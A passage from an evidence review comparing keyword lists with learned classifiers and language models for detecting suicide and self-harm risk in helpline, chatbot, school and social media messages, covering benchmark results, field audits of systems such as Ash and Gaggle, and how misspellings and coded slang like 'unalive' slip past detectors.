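GPT-4o mini was almost two years old when Bloom and colleagues published, and was a cheap model even when new. Its result shows that a general-purpose language model with a sensible prompt does not automatically beat a carefully adapted word list, but not how a larger, newer or fine-tuned model would do. Bloom and colleagues chose not to fine-tune a model because they could not have shared it without risking exposure of the teenagers' messages. *In their own words* (Treves and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on what adolescents typed before going into hospital, used the lexicon again and gave the "lack of validated transformer models for youth suicide language" as the reason.

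*Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compared a lexicon with larger models at detecting about a dozen issues, including suicide, bullying and eating disorders. For each issue, the task was to separate texts on that issue from texts on the others. The texts were conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline, and posts from mental health forums on Reddit.

The Suicide Risk Lexicon lists words and phrases for 49 risk factors. A logistic regression sets each factor's weight from labelled examples. The researchers compared the lexicon with LIWC, a general-purpose lexicon that psychologists often use, and with language models given instructions but no training examples.

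The figures in the table are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on a threshold.

| Detector | Training examples per issue | AUC, Crisis Text Line | AUC, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 100 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
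| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 7B | none | 0.82 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | none | not tested | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | not tested | 0.91 |

With 4,000 labelled examples, the specialised lexicon was slightly ahead of the language models on both datasets. With 300 it was slightly behind, and with 100 it was far behind. The lexicon's lead depended on having thousands of labelled texts from the same source, which a new service would not have. The gap is also small enough for details of the set-up to matter. For example, about 3% of the language models' answers were unreadable, and the researchers replaced them with random scores.

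For privacy reasons, Low and colleagues did not send the helpline conversations to outside companies. They tested only the Gemma models on these conversations, because they could run those models on their own computers. The smallest, Gemma 2B, had an AUC of just 0.61. A crisis line under similar constraints has to compare a word list with the models it can host itself, which may be much weaker than the best ones available.

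The same researchers also tested each detector on phrases that every clinician on a panel had rated as highly typical of an issue, such as "anorexia" for eating disorders. GPT-4o recognised 94% on average. Gemma 7B averaged 91% but recognised only half of the phrases for its worst issue. LIWC with 4,000 training examples recognised 77% on the helpline data, even though its AUC of 0.82 was the same as Gemma's. A detector can miss a telling phrase every time and still score well if the phrase is rare in the test data. The Suicide Risk Lexicon recognised 99%, which was almost guaranteed because the phrases came from that lexicon.

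Low and colleagues write that an existing lexicon is rarely the best choice, because it ignores context and tends to predict less well. Lexicons also miss rewordings, so an entry for "suicide attempt" does not match "attempted suicide".

### How widely learned detectors differ

Models differ widely, so comparing one rule list with one model reveals little about either type. Nelson and colleagues ran three filters on their 1,800 simulated messages and on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from Aegis, a collection from the chip company NVIDIA. All three filters use large language models. Verily's uses a detailed clinical prompt, while NVIDIA's and OpenAI's are general content moderation models.

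| Filter | Recall, simulated | Specificity, simulated | Recall, Aegis | Specificity, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |

On the simulated messages, recall ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 among detectors of the same broad type, partly because the companies built their filters to find different things. OpenAI's model has no category for neglect or psychosis, and it flagged only 10% of the neglect messages and 21% of the psychosis messages, compared with 92% of the messages about violence toward others. But it also flagged only 68% of the suicide messages, which it is meant to detect, so different definitions explain much of its low recall but not all of it.

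On the Aegis messages, which all concern suicide and self-harm, the differences in recall shrank to ten percentage points and the differences in specificity were no longer statistically significant. NVIDIA's filter may have scored higher on these messages than it would on unfamiliar ones, because the company had used messages from Aegis to train it.

Verily's filter raised 7 false alarms on 900 harmless simulated messages and 56 on 397 harmless Aegis messages. The rate was probably lower on the simulated messages because they were about things like appointments, insurance and diet, which hardly resemble a crisis. Deshpande and Warren had the same problem when they trained their detector on posts about football and video games. If crises were as rare as one message in 200, the simulated results imply that 38% of the Verily filter's flags and 68% of the OpenAI model's would be correct, while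 the Aegis results imply 3% and 4%.

The study had no keyword baseline, which is a serious gap. Most of the simulated crisis messages were explicit and the harmless ones were mostly routine, so a decent keyword list might also have done well. The test therefore can't show that the task needed a language model. Eight of the nine authors reported jobs and shares at Verily, which also paid for the study. This is a reason to put more weight on the Aegis messages, which Verily did not write, though it does not make the counts wrong.

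Training on relevant examples can prevent most missed detections. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2026) tested several detectors on the same 2,000 posts labelled as suicidal ideation. A language model missed 32.5% of them before fine-tuning and 9.1% after. A classifier built specifically for mental health text missed 2.0%.

However, those figures are hard to interpret because posts were labelled as suicidal ideation according to the Reddit forum they came from, and no clinician had judged them. A detector trained on such labels learns to recognise a forum, including its users' habits and favourite topics. The untrained model had not learned these, so some of its "misses" may have been posts with no suicidal content.

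### Grading severity instead of flagging

Krishnan and colleagues had the detectors sort 516 posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, into the four levels from "Indicator" to "Attempt". Because every post came from that forum, the study tests how well detectors tell these levels apart, not whether they can find a crisis among ordinary messages.

OpenAI's moderation model was good at the coarse distinction. When the researchers merged the two lower levels into one group and the two higher levels into another, its F1 for the higher group was 0.860. A detector that put every post in the higher group would get 0.787, because that group contains 335 of the 516 posts. The plain word-count model scored 0.858, almost the same as OpenAI's model, and GPT-4o with the psychiatrist's prompt scored 0.724.

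The moderation model did much worse on all four levels, with a macro F1 of 0.395. Its main error was rating posts too high: it put 69 of the 123 "Behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "Ideation" posts in "Attempt", the level that calls for an emergency response. A service that acted on those ratings would send urgent help to many people who needed a conversation and a safety plan.

Krishnan and colleagues attribute Claude Haiku 4.5's lead, at 0.562, to the clinical definitions in the psychiatrist's prompt, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. The moderation model and Claude differ in both their instructions and what their developers built them to do. The researchers didn't test Claude with a bare prompt containing no definitions, which they would have needed to do to separate the two effects. They tried three versions of the clinical prompt on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and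 the results differed by only about 0.02, so exact wording seems to matter little once the definitions are included.

This study also includes the newest models in any of these comparisons, and they were not the best. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.505 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520. Both are larger and slower than Haiku 4.5, and neither was clearly better than GPT-4o, which scored 0.509. Fable 5 also cost about seven times as much per post as Haiku. Most of these models scored so close together that chance could explain their order. Still, nothing here suggests that Bloom and colleagues would have got a very different result with a newer model. But their task was different, and none of these studies compares a 2026 model with a word list on the same everyday messages.

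Weaker models benefit from size. In a 2026 study discussed by Krishnan and colleagues, Kalinich and colleagues tested 127 openly available models on tasks that included detecting suicidal thoughts. Newer and larger models did better, but special training on mental health text gave no reliable gain. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a model must first be capable enough to follow the task, and that the definition it receives matters more after that. This fits Gemma 2B's poor results on the helpline data.

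The results also depended on the kind of text. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step before answering lowered its macro F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435. On a second set of 405 single sentences, which a clinician wrote for the purpose, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 72% to 77%. The moderation model's F1 for the higher group, by contrast, fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 on the single sentences, below the 0.50 a detector would get by putting everything in that group. Someone who tested only on short, clean sentences would therefore choose a different set-up from someone who tested only on long posts.

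### Which differences come from the type of detector

The definition of a true case can affect a score more than the choice of detector. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector much like the one from Low and colleagues, a regression that weighs counts from a lexicon. The lexicon covered 38 categories, the longest with more than 400 phrases. The data were 3,309 chats with an Israeli crisis hotline, all involving callers at some risk of suicide. The detector had to pick out the 312 in which the danger was so immediate that the hotline called in the police or child protection.

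Its AUC was 0.69, with a precision of 47% and a recall of 49%. The Suicide Risk Lexicon had an average AUC of 0.86 on Crisis Text Line. The two studies also differ in language and callers, so the definition does not explain the whole gap. But the second task is harder because talk of suicide, which separates a suicidal caller from one who is being bullied, helps little when every caller is suicidal.

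Preparation for the particular data matters about as much. The youth lexicon beat GPT-4o mini after its authors had refined it on similar entries, while lists not adapted to those entries lost to the same model. The Suicide Risk Lexicon outperformed the large models only after it had thousands of local examples. The classifier built for mental health posts beat a general language model by a wide margin. In each case one method had more preparation, so none of these results shows whether word lists or learned models are better.

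A comparison of detector types is cleaner when both are trained on the same labelled data. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, did this with 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis chat service in the western United States. Counsellors had rated about 15% of the conversations as higher risk. One detector was logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts. The other was a transformer, which the researchers had first trained further on 120,000 SafeUT conversations without risk labels to adapt it to the language used there.

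| Measure | Word-count model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39.5% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 92.9% |
| Precision | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.904 |

The transformer missed far fewer higher-risk conversations than the word-count model, but it also flagged far more conversations overall. In a test set of about 600, it would catch roughly 20 more higher-risk conversations and raise roughly 25 more false alarms. Much of the difference in recall therefore comes from the threshold, since the AUCs, which don't depend on one, are only two points apart.

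Other studies with shared training data also favour transformers, by varying amounts. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 chats with a German crisis service for young people. A transformer reached an AUC of 0.89, and a simpler neural network that represents each word by the same numbers in every context reached 0.77. With only 337 chats in the test set, the confidence intervals overlap. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (2026) used medical notes on American veterans. The language models' representations matched or outperformed word counts, depending on the setting.

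With equal training, a model that uses words in context seems to have a real but often modest advantage over one that counts them. None of the three studies included a handwritten keyword list. Such a list, with no fitted weights, would probably do somewhat worse than a word-count model with plenty of good training data, since the model can use every word in the vocabulary, with weights fitted to the data. A list would have to be justified by other advantages, such as needing few labels or being easy to check.

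Errors in the labels limit how finely any of these detectors can be ranked. Broadbent and colleagues had four people reread the conversations that the transformer got wrong. The reviewers judged 15 of its 32 apparent misses to be lower risk, agreeing with the model rather than the counsellor, and found some discussion of suicide in 20 of its 33 apparent false alarms. SafeUT's counsellors are trained clinical social workers, but they often handle several conversations at once and fill in the risk rating afterwards. If nearly half of a detector's recorded misses are open to dispute, a lead of two or three points over another detector may depend more on who labelled the conversations than on which detector recognises risk better.

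## Audits of detectors in real use

The results of a test on prepared data depend heavily on how researchers chose the harmless messages. An audit of a detector in use draws on the messages people actually typed, in which crises are as rare as they really are, and auditors can trace a flag to the banner, phone call or police visit that resulted.

Prepared tests can make a detector look better or worse than it is in real use. Verily's filter did better on easy simulated messages than on harder ones, while a detector at the American telehealth company Cerebral scored lower on the prepared test than on live messages. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Cerebral's system, which detects crises in patients' messages to their care teams. Its specificity was 0.12 on 481 labelled messages and, after retraining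 on more data, 0.97 on a month of live ones. To find enough crises to label, the researchers had collected messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis, so the harmless messages in that set were probably much bleaker than usual.

False alarms are fairly easy to count because somebody usually reads the flags, but misses are harder to count because they are among the messages nobody reads. In the earlier example of a million messages, a team could read all the written rule's flags in 45 hours, but the 150 crises the rule misses are scattered among 998,650 unflagged messages. A random sample of 10,000 of those would take about 333 hours to read and contain one or two of the missed crises.

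Auditors therefore look for less laborious ways to find misses. At Cerebral, the only recorded misses were messages that other staff noticed and passed on to the crisis team. The researchers presumed that every other unflagged message was harmless, so their reported recall of about 97% is probably too high.

### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, and searched more actively for missed cases. They drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

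Ash has two ways of responding to risk. The chatbot model can recognise a crisis and give the user a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States. An independent classifier also reads the user's messages, but not the chatbot's replies. Its first stage uses embeddings and is designed for high recall. Its second stage, a slower LLM, checks what the first stage flags and is designed for precision. If both stages flag a message, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

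The researchers looked for the classifier's misses by running an LLM judge four times on every conversation to detect suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. In the September batch, one flag in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This produced more false alarms than they could review, so the December batch required three.

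| Conversations | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed: no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Reviewed: risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, and the chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The classifier therefore missed at least 80 conversations that clinicians considered risky, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The three conversations in which it failed to do so all involved self-injury. One user mentioned "SH", an ambiguous abbreviation, at the very end of a session. Another promised the chatbot that they would contact a person but received no helpline number. In the third, the chatbot talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning resources, though the user had received them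 a week earlier and received them again three days later.

The chatbot was thus an effective backup in the cases the audit found. It matters little which component provides a helpline number. The classifier's misses would matter more in a service where a flag alerts a relative or a crisis worker, since a chatbot's reply alerts neither.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800, and nobody reviewed another 456. The chatbot failed in 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The whole system's failure rate among true cases that the judge flagged must be between about 0.6% and 3.75%, depending on how many of the 456 unreviewed conversations were true cases.

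### How much of the risk the classifier caught

The audit found 80 misses but did not count the true cases the classifier caught, so the classifier's recall is uncertain. If all 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were true cases, the classifier caught 456 of 536, or 85%. If only half were, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. Both figures leave out any true cases that the judge did not flag.

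In a second part of the audit, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000 rather than selected by the judge, without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six true cases.

Catching six out of six cases is a recall of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that misses four cases in ten would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The same interval applies to the chatbot, so six cases are too few to rule out that it fails to give resources more than 40% of the time.

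The researchers use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate. When a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*, here 3/600, or 0.5%. This is a share of all conversations, and it is low mainly because only about 1% of them contained any risk.

Stamatis and colleagues don't report how many of the six cases the classifier flagged, but the sample still gives a rough upper limit on its recall. Six cases in 600 suggest about 200 in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those 200, its recall was at most 60%. Because six is a small count, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 75 cases to about 430. At 430, recall could be as high as 81%. The lower end is below the 80 misses already confirmed, so the sample sets no useful minimum.

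This also makes the 85% figure doubtful. That figure assumes 536 true cases, which is more than the sample's upper limit, so some of the 456 unreviewed conversations probably did not meet the clinicians' definition. The evidence suggests that the classifier missed a substantial share of true cases, but the exact share is unknown. Precision is also unknown, because the audit did not report how many conversations the classifier flagged but the judge did not.

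The count of 80 is probably low, because the stricter December threshold excluded conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice. In September, there were 318 such conversations. None was a failure of the whole system, but the classifier may have missed some that the chatbot handled.

The judge's definition of risk also limits what the audit could find. The judge is instructed, in most cases, not to flag a user who explicitly denies intent and is engaged and seeking help, even if the user has passive thoughts of death. A person who plays down real danger could fit that description. The judge, the chatbot and the classifier's second stage are also all language models, so they may overlook the same indirect wording. Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures of the whole system, after allowing for the judge's possible misses.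 That estimate assumes the judge catches such failures as often as other cases, but a conversation that two language models have already misread is probably harder than average for a third.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received research funding from it. The transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders cannot repeat the review. But the paper counts all three failures against the system, including the ones with mitigating circumstances, and reports 97% agreement between the psychologists. The company's involvement is a reason for an independent audit with more true cases, especially of the 456 conversations that no clinician read.

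### School alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Audits of school monitoring, by contrast, contain good evidence on false alarms and almost none on misses. The Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) analysed alerts from Gaggle, a company that scans what students write and store on school accounts. The news agency obtained the data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

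The officials therefore considered about a third of the alerts worth attention, which is a reasonable result for rare-event detection. They also said that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But the officials are not clinicians, "nonissue" is a loose category, and nobody checked the material that produced no alert.

Within weeks of the launch in November 2023, the superintendent told the school board that staff were unprepared for the volume and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. He blamed a lack of training.

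Some of the best-known errors in Lawrence came from Gaggle's scanning of images for nudity. Administrators called in members of a photography class over pictures that the software had already deleted from their accounts. Students who had kept copies showed the alarm was false. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes security guards taking one student out of class for questioning. The student later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The district said it had since adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. Because the Lawrence total includes images, the one-third figure is not the precision of a text detector and can't fairly be compared with the precision figures from the labelled tests.

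Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports that they allege, among other things, that Gaggle often intercepted students' messages asking teachers, counsellors or parents for help before those messages arrived. If that is true, even a correct flag could delay the help a student asked for. No court has ruled on the allegation yet. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the trial is due in January 2027 and that the district has switched to another monitoring company, ManagedMethods. Student journalists waited months for documents they had requested about the switch, and a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees for breaking the state's open records law.

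Consequences elsewhere were more serious. In Tennessee in August 2023, officers arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in her chat with friends. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched. She spent the night in jail, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school should have treated the remark as "a teachable moment". Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so a fixed response to the flag caused much of the harm. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. Lurye does not report how many of these were justified.

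Correct alerts can also cause harm. The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that a self-harm alert in Durham, North Carolina, led to a student being outed to their family, according to an LGBTQ+ advocate. The school board stopped using Gaggle, the monitoring software. The article also reports that no independent study has shown that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence.

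### What produces a Gaggle alert

A keyword list could have caused the Lawrence errors, but so could a learned model that gives certain words a high weight. The complaints about the software fit either explanation. One student said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health", and the Tennessee girl's mother complained that the software was "picking up random words".

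In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) said it used "a combination of keywords, algorithms, and machine learning", followed by human review. It trained its models on an average of 45 million items that its reviewers had labelled as concerning or irrelevant, tested them on another 25 million, and updated them every four to eight weeks. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes the same mix and adds that the company includes filters for local slang at a district's request. Gaggle does not report in either document what share of the flags each component triggers.

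People also make part of the decision. Under the procedure in the letter, one reviewer reads each flagged item with the surrounding text and discards false positives. A second reviewer then judges how serious the rest are. Gaggle emails the school about less urgent items and telephones about urgent ones. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life seems to be in immediate danger, Gaggle contacts the police.

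According to Gaggle's *Unlocking Student Safety*, an undated marketing article, reviewers send alerts for less than 3% of what the software flags. If Lawrence's alerts went through the same process, reviewers had already approved the ones about the homework and the college essay, so the errors were theirs as well as the software's. Together, the two figures suggest that only about one in a hundred automated flags pointed to something a school considered real. This estimate is rough because it combines a company-wide figure with one district's judgements, which may be from a different year.

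The quality of the review is also in dispute. The letter describes extensive internal training. LA School Report, however, found that as many as 600 of the reviewers at any time were contractors, while about two dozen were employees with several weeks of training, and that executives argued the contractors' work did not require much training. Quick, lightly trained reviewers could mistakenly alert a school to an essay about mental health or discard an indirect farewell, but the school's records would show only the first kind of error.

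Gaggle reports sending about 360,000 alerts in the 2020–21 school year after scanning roughly 10 billion items, or about 36 alerts per million items. The company believes the alerts saved 1,408 lives. These figures don't measure how many alerts were correct or how many students in danger triggered none. Lurye notes that monitoring companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a school keeps its own records. Prince and the Electronic Frontier Foundation used public records requests to show that false flags from GoGuardian, a competitor of Gaggle, far outnumbered accurate ones.

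The Lawrence figures can't be used as evidence for or against either type of detector without a record of which component raised each alert. They describe the output of the whole system, including its reviewers and the school's settings.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

The Ash audit assessed each conversation largely by itself. The judge had summaries of the user's history, but its prompt allowed it to flag only something in the current session, so the audit would not have counted a danger as missed if it became visible only across several sessions.

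OpenAI tried to address this kind of risk in May 2026, when it announced the safety summaries described earlier, which are temporary notes on previous signs of danger. It also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context when deciding how to answer a later request. For example, someone might express despair in one conversation and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines in the next. OpenAI reported the following increases in the rate of safe replies.

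| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI did not publish the rates before the change, which makes the gains hard to interpret. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and these would leave very different numbers of people with an unsafe answer. The tests used difficult conversations that OpenAI had constructed to resemble high-risk situations, so they are closer to the prepared tests of the previous section than to an audit of live use. Because they measured the final reply, the gains could come from better detection, better answers after detection, or both.

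OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error can affect later conversations. If a summary wrongly records a novelist's dialogue as the novelist's own intention, for instance, ChatGPT could become cautious about harmless requests for as long as the summary lasts. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the comparison did not measure how often the system raises false alarms about people who write about dark subjects.

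Tracking context also makes a detector harder to audit. A reviewer can't tell from the final message alone whether the flag was right. They have to trust the summary of the earlier conversations or read the conversations themselves, which takes longer and exposes more of the user's private life.

### Rules and a classifier on the same live traffic

No published field study seems to have run a rule list and a learned classifier separately on the same live messages and checked what each one missed. The Cerebral study comes closest. It used both and reported results for each, but ran them in sequence.

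Cerebral's rule list contained 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, and 9,795 of them matched the list. Only 529 of the matches (5.4%) were crises, under a broad definition that included ambiguous messages such as "I need help". A logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of words and short phrases then scored the matches. It passed about 780 of them to the crisis team, and 66% of those were crises. The classifier removed about 9,000 of the list's roughly 9,270 false alarms and missed 13 crises.

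Cerebral's staff had decided that a missed crisis was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the list alone scores about 66 on the method from Flores and colleagues, and the two stages together score about 503, so the classifier was clearly worth adding. But the researchers had made the list broad because a second stage would follow it. A list designed to work alone would have been narrower, with fewer false alarms and more misses.

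The crisis team's typical time from message to review also fell from more than nine hours to around ten minutes. Part of that gain may come from having a dedicated alert channel, which a rule list could also have fed.

The list's recall is uncertain. Swaminathan and colleagues say in one place that it missed 28 crises and in another that it missed 4, which puts its recall at 95% or 99%, before allowing for crises that nobody reported. The four they examined contained phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The classifier might have caught some of them, but it never ran on the 92,676 messages that the list excluded.

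## Tests with slang, misspelling and coded language

Cerebral's word list missed plain English phrases such as "not exist" because nobody had thought to add them. A detector can also miss a message because the writer misspelled a word, used slang newer than the detector, or deliberately chose a word that moderation would not recognise. An overall recall figure does not separate these causes, which need different fixes.

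### Why changed wording gets through

Spelling mistakes are the most predictable of these problems because people make much the same ones from year to year, whatever the detector does. An exact-match list misses every misspelling it doesn't contain. A pattern such as "suicid*" matches any ending but misses words with a mistake in the first six letters. Rules that allow one wrong, missing or extra letter catch more typing errors, but such a rule for "die" also matches "diet", "dye" and "lie".

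A word-count model has no weight for a word missing from its training data, so a new misspelling of "kill" adds nothing to the score. Models that count short runs of letters instead of whole words handle "depresion" better, because it shares most of its three-letter runs with "depression". A transformer usually breaks an unfamiliar word into pieces and interprets them using the surrounding words, so a typing error in an otherwise clear sentence often doesn't affect the result.

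New slang is harder to detect than misspellings because it may look nothing like the word it replaces, in which case looser patterns and letter runs don't help. A model that reads context can sometimes infer the meaning of an unknown verb from the rest of the sentence, but a four-word message provides little context. An old word with a new meaning can be even harder, because the model has already learned the old meaning.

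People who want to avoid moderation choose words that the filter doesn't list, and they can switch to others once those are added. The best-known example is "unalive", which social media users adopted to talk about death and suicide without having their posts removed. Someone who types it to a chatbot may be trying to avoid a filter, or may just be used to the word from elsewhere. People can also deliberately evade learned detectors.

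### How people write under moderation

Early research on altered spellings looked at Instagram, which had banned searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), a later study of more than two million Instagram posts, found that these spellings became more common over time and less like the original word. A keyword list that included the first variants would therefore have needed new entries for the later ones.

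Users probably didn't alter spellings only to avoid the ban. Newcomers who adopted the more heavily altered spellings stayed active for longer, and posts that used them received more likes. These are correlations, and people already committed to the community may have adopted its spellings sooner. But *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, a review of research on online self-injury groups, also describes slang as strengthening a group's identity as well as concealing what its members are talking about. Users could therefore keep using a spelling after the filter it was meant to evade is gone.

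These older studies covered public hashtags, which people choose partly so that others will find their posts. People don't need hashtags to talk to a chatbot, so how fast wording changes on Instagram is a poor guide to how fast it changes in private messages.

Researchers use the word "algospeak" for wording that people choose to get past automated moderation. Haime and Biddle (2025), in *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, searched four platforms for both plain and coded terms. Plain searches for suicide and self-harm returned no results on Instagram, TikTok or Tumblr, which offered support resources instead. But at least one coded term returned results on each of them, and these searches led to more graphic and harmful material and to further coded tags. The fourth platform, a small mental health app called Tellmi, allowed both kinds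 of search and returned nothing harmful. Tellmi relies entirely on human moderators, so nobody can post between 11 p.m. and 8:30 a.m., when the moderators are offline. Finding at least one coded term that worked on each of the other three platforms shows that their filters had gaps, but not how large the gaps were.

*Digital mental health and hidden support* examined TikTok posts about self-injury and found that 82.2% of the titles mentioned no mental illness or disorder. Only 25.8% of titles referred to the writer's own experience, and many posts used "you" or "they" instead of "I". A rule that requires first-person wording would miss many of these posts even if its word list were complete. None of the posts carried a sensitive-content warning from TikTok, and the researchers think the indirect language may be why.

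The text may contain no sign of crisis or harm. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) points out that users also communicate through images and sounds, whose meaning changes quickly. Some imagery now found in videos promoting eating disorders was less commonly associated with them before the early 2020s. Older training videos would contain few examples of this use, so learned classifiers go out of date, as keyword lists do.

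A coded term does not always mark harmful content. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos under tags that people use to evade moderation of eating-disorder content. For several tags, the summaries were mainly about recovery and mutual support. One of the tags was a pop star's name, so a filter that blocked it would block posts by music fans as well as by people in recovery. GPT-4 summarised only the descriptions, which can mention recovery even when the video is harmful.

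The reverse also happens. *A Novel Hashtag Density Method for Identifying Suicide and Self-Harm Content* (Pastro, Ekstein and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of top TikTok videos under each tag that mentioned or included self-injury or suicidal thoughts. Tags that appeared to promote prevention or awareness had the highest shares. A video about preventing suicide will naturally mention suicide, and the measure counts it the same as a harmful one. Both studies suggest that a crisis detector should not judge a person by a tag or a single word alone.

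### Changing one feature at a time

Functional testing checks a detector for one weakness at a time. The tester writes short messages that differ in a single feature and decides in advance which of them the detector should flag. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a hate speech detector, which should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". A detector that flags every message containing the word "hate" would wrongly flag the second.

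*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the model for this kind of test. It contains test cases for 29 separate abilities, chosen from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Developers usually test a detector on messages held back from the same dataset as its training data. Röttger and colleagues argued that this hides specific weaknesses and can overstate how well the detector will do elsewhere, because the held-back messages have the same gaps as the rest. Their tests revealed critical weaknesses in close to state-of-the-art transformers and in two popular commercial products. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages and adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script.

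The same method works for crisis language. Here are five invented messages, run through the rule set and the learned scorer from the earlier four-message example. For this test, the correct answer is to flag a message only when its writer is the person at risk.

| Change | Message | Should it flag? | Rule set | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I want to kill myself tonight." | Yes | 4 points: flag | 0.86: flag |
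| Misspelling | "I want to kil myself tonight." | Yes | 1 point: no flag | 0.15: no flag |
| Slang | "I want to unalive myself tonight." | Yes | 1 point: no flag | 0.15: no flag |
| Harmless verb | "I want to treat myself tonight." | No | 1 point: no flag | 0.15: no flag |
| Quotation | "My character says, 'I want to kill myself tonight.'" | No | 4 points: flag | 0.86: flag |

Both detectors give the misspelled message and the slang message the same score as the one about a treat. If one true case in fifty contained wording like this, missing all of them would lower overall recall by two percentage points, which would be easy to overlook. A functional test shows that a detector fails on a feature such as slang, but it doesn't measure how often that feature appears in real messages.

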